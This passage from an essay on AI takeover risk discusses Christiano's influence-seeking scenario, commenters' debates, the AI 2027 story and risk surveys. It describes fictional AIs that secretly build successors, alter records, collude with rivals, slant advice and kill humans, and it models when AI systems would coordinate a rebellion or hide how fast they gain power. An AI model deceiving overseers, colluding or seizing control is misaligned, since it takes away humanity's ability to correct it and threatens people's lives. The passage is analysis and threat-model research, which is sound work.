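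The post doesn't explain what would make a failure unrecoverable. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether AI systems would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure. He also asked how well they would need to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Without answers to these questions, nobody can say whether $p$ is closer to 0.01 or 0.5.

### Losing control without a disaster

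People could also lose control quietly, as in Christiano's example of military leaders who find that the machines ignore an order. In his later talk, Christiano said leaders might not expect this because AI may take over the work of deploying AI systems, which today often requires people to understand those systems quite well.

Leaders could hold drills to check whether an AI system still obeys them, but a successful drill might prove little if obeying doesn't reduce the system's control. For example, a system that controls a fleet of drones still controls them after moving them to another base on command. A better test would be to order it to give half the fleet to human crews, with no date for getting it back.

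The condition for a break doesn't measure how much control people still have. A system with $C = 60$ might carry on because people treat it fairly and could stop it if it misbehaved, or because it expects to gain control of nearly everything in the end anyway. Wei Dai raised the second possibility in the comments. Such a system would have no reason to dispossess people by force, but he thought this outcome almost as bad as the catastrophe because people would still lose most of the future.

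### The trusted adviser in AI 2027

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might develop over the following few years. In one of its two endings, an AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to gather power for Agent-4. Although Agent-4's makers have already seen signs that it is working against them, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

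Agent-5 gains influence through all three channels Christiano named. It develops profitable products and gives officials better advice than anyone else. It is also such good company that almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Within months, most senior officials trust it, and losing it would feel to them like losing both a best friend and a laptop.

At this point Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It therefore works within existing institutions and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. It keeps gaining authority by serving people well, so $C$ is high and $p$ is still rising. By mid-2028, it still needs permission for major decisions but almost always gets it. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle, it kills nearly all of them.

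The forecasters think their story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe they can trust it and have other things to worry about. That seems right, and it makes the story less far-fetched than one that depends on irresistible persuasion. But the story assumes that training gives Agent-4 aims opposed to people's, which sceptics dispute. It also follows one dominant company through very fast progress, whereas Christiano imagined many systems in broad use.

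A few people in the story notice that Agent-5's advice seems to play down arguments for actions that would harm its interests, but others dismiss this as circumstantial.

AI progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on its quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at about 70% to 90%. If that pace held, the events that the scenario places in December 2027 would come between spring 2028 and early 2029. These grades cover only speed, and forecasters who predicted it correctly could still be wrong about the goals the systems would have.

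### Whether the systems would police one another

Ngo also questioned whether influential systems would want a catastrophe. The most influential systems have the most to lose, so they would have a reason to police one another and help prevent a catastrophe. He compared them with world leaders. If every leader staged a coup at the same time, the world might be unable to recover, but this isn't very likely, because leaders have no strong way to coordinate or to hold one another to a deal afterwards.

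Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be the faster or surer way for AI systems to gain influence. The systems might expect people to take away their influence eventually, or see a chance to seize what people own. They might also expect frightened people to give them more power to deal with the crisis.

Dai also thought that many systems could break away without a strong agreement. In China's warlord era, which began in 1916, many military commanders turned their forces into private armies at around the same time. Dai suspected that leaders of rich democracies don't do the same mainly because they can't see what they would gain.

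The Chinese example shows that defectors needn't trust one another. It also shows why a system might hesitate to defect, since the warlords went on to fight one another for years and many lost what they had seized. They broke away when the central government was already weak, which supports Christiano's view that a crisis would come first.

A small model shows how Ngo and Dai could both be right. Suppose that ten equally powerful systems could overthrow people if at least six rebelled together. Each system values success at 100, failure at 0 and carrying on as before at 30, so it rebels if it thinks the chance of success is above 30%. If a system thinks each of the other nine has an independent 20% chance of joining, it expects only a 2% chance of getting the five partners it needs, so it carries on. If it thinks each has a 50% chance of joining, its chance of getting enough partners is also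 50%, so it rebels.

The same ten systems, with the same aims, might therefore keep the peace for decades or all break it within a week, depending on what each expected the others to do. A public event such as a war could change all their expectations at once.

Copies of a single model would have to guess less about one another, because each could expect the others to reason as it did. Nearly all the agents that joined forces against Hugging Face in July were copies of one model. Systems from different developers could more plausibly police one another, especially if some of them have no aims that conflict with people's.

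AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional case in which rivalry between AIs only partly helps. The US government has Agent-4 and a competing company's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 finds good evidence that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then, a Chinese AI with hidden aims has obtained a copy of Agent-4 and joined forces with it. A fictional scenario can't show how often rivals would collude, but this one shows that competition between AI systems protects people only if a system gains more by exposing a rival than by joining it.

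Ngo replied to Dai that everything depended on whether a group of systems could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He expected AI systems to become as powerful as countries eventually if they remained unaligned, but he was very unsure. It would depend, for example, on whether attack was easier than defence, how many powerful systems were mostly on people's side, and how willing the others were to take risks.

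Carl Shulman, another commenter, raised the possibility of a mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remain under human control. He thought a world at one extreme or the other was more likely, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI, while people who had lost the power to fix things would go on to lose nearly everything.

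### Peace through trade

AI systems might also stay peaceful because they gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that a system with aims of its own is less likely to rebel if it can pursue them legally. A system that owns nothing, and that people can delete whenever they like, has little to lose by rebelling, but savings and contracts would give it a stake in the law that protects them.

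Legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and advanced AI systems could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. To avoid this, they propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them.

Suppose each side gets 3 from an uneasy peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, but attacking is still the best response to an attack. So each side also needs confidence that the other will keep the peace, and Salib and Goldstein think many small, mutually profitable deals could build that confidence.

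This works only if the law can still bind the most powerful party. A court can order an AI system to pay its debts, but the order means little if AI systems also run the police and the banks. The British settlers in New Zealand broke their agreements with Māori once they were strong enough. A more hopeful example is that working people could easily overpower retirees but don't seize their savings, partly because nobody's property would then be safe. But retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire. AI systems may have no such reason to protect people's property.

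People also need something to trade. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee the weaker party a decent income. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $1, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than $1 for it. People would then have to live mostly on what they owned, such as land and shares in data centres, and those who owned nothing would depend on tax-funded support or charity. Even the owners' share of the world's wealth would shrink if AI systems' savings grew faster than theirs.

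A deal that suits both people and AI systems now may not suit both later. Suppose people could shut AI systems down with a 90% chance of success today, but only a 20% chance in ten years. The systems might sincerely promise to always respect people's property, but by then people would have little power to enforce that promise. Knowing this, people might prefer to shut the systems down while they still had a good chance of succeeding, and the systems would have a reason to hide how fast they were gaining power.

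Property rights could make this worse. Suppose a successful break from human control is worth 100 to a system and a failed one is worth nothing. Property rights raise the value of good conduct to the system from 5 to 30, but also let it save and invest until its chance of a successful break rises from 1% to 50%. Before the reform, the expected value of a break was 1, so the system kept behaving well. Afterwards it is 50, which is more than 30, so the system breaks. In this example, property rights would prevent a break only if they made good conduct worth more than 50.

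This seems the most serious objection, but it counts against unlimited rights more than against all rights. A law could let AI systems earn and spend money but limit how much each could own and bar them from controlling weapons. At a 1% chance of success, even a small income would give a system enough reason to behave. The companies that own the systems would probably resist such a law because it would give away part of their profits.

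Some systems may not want anything that property could buy. A bookkeeping assistant that cares only about accurate books has no use for savings and wouldn't need payment to behave well. The proposal matters most for systems with long-term aims that money can serve, and it works best if a fair share would satisfy them.

### How likely researchers think it is

Researchers have estimated the danger, but few of their estimates are about influence-seeking systems in particular. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) came closest. It asked researchers in AI safety and governance to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's potential, and to judge which of several scenarios was responsible. One was the scenario described in Part II of Christiano's post.

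The 75 respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario was a clear favourite. Their answers are now mainly of historical interest because they date from 2020, before ChatGPT. The question also assumed a catastrophe, so the answers don't show how likely one is.

Christiano guessed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This estimate combines how likely the failure is with how much people would lose, so a 15% chance of losing everything and a 30% chance of losing half would both count as 15%.

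In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. The step closest to the point where influence becomes loss of control is that AI systems seeking power in harmful ways go on to disempower nearly everyone. He gave this a 40% probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. In 2021, he put the probability of the whole series happening by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% the following year.

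For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group, asked only about cases where this outcome came from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because the second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen. The wording, or chance differences between the groups, could therefore have doubled the estimate.
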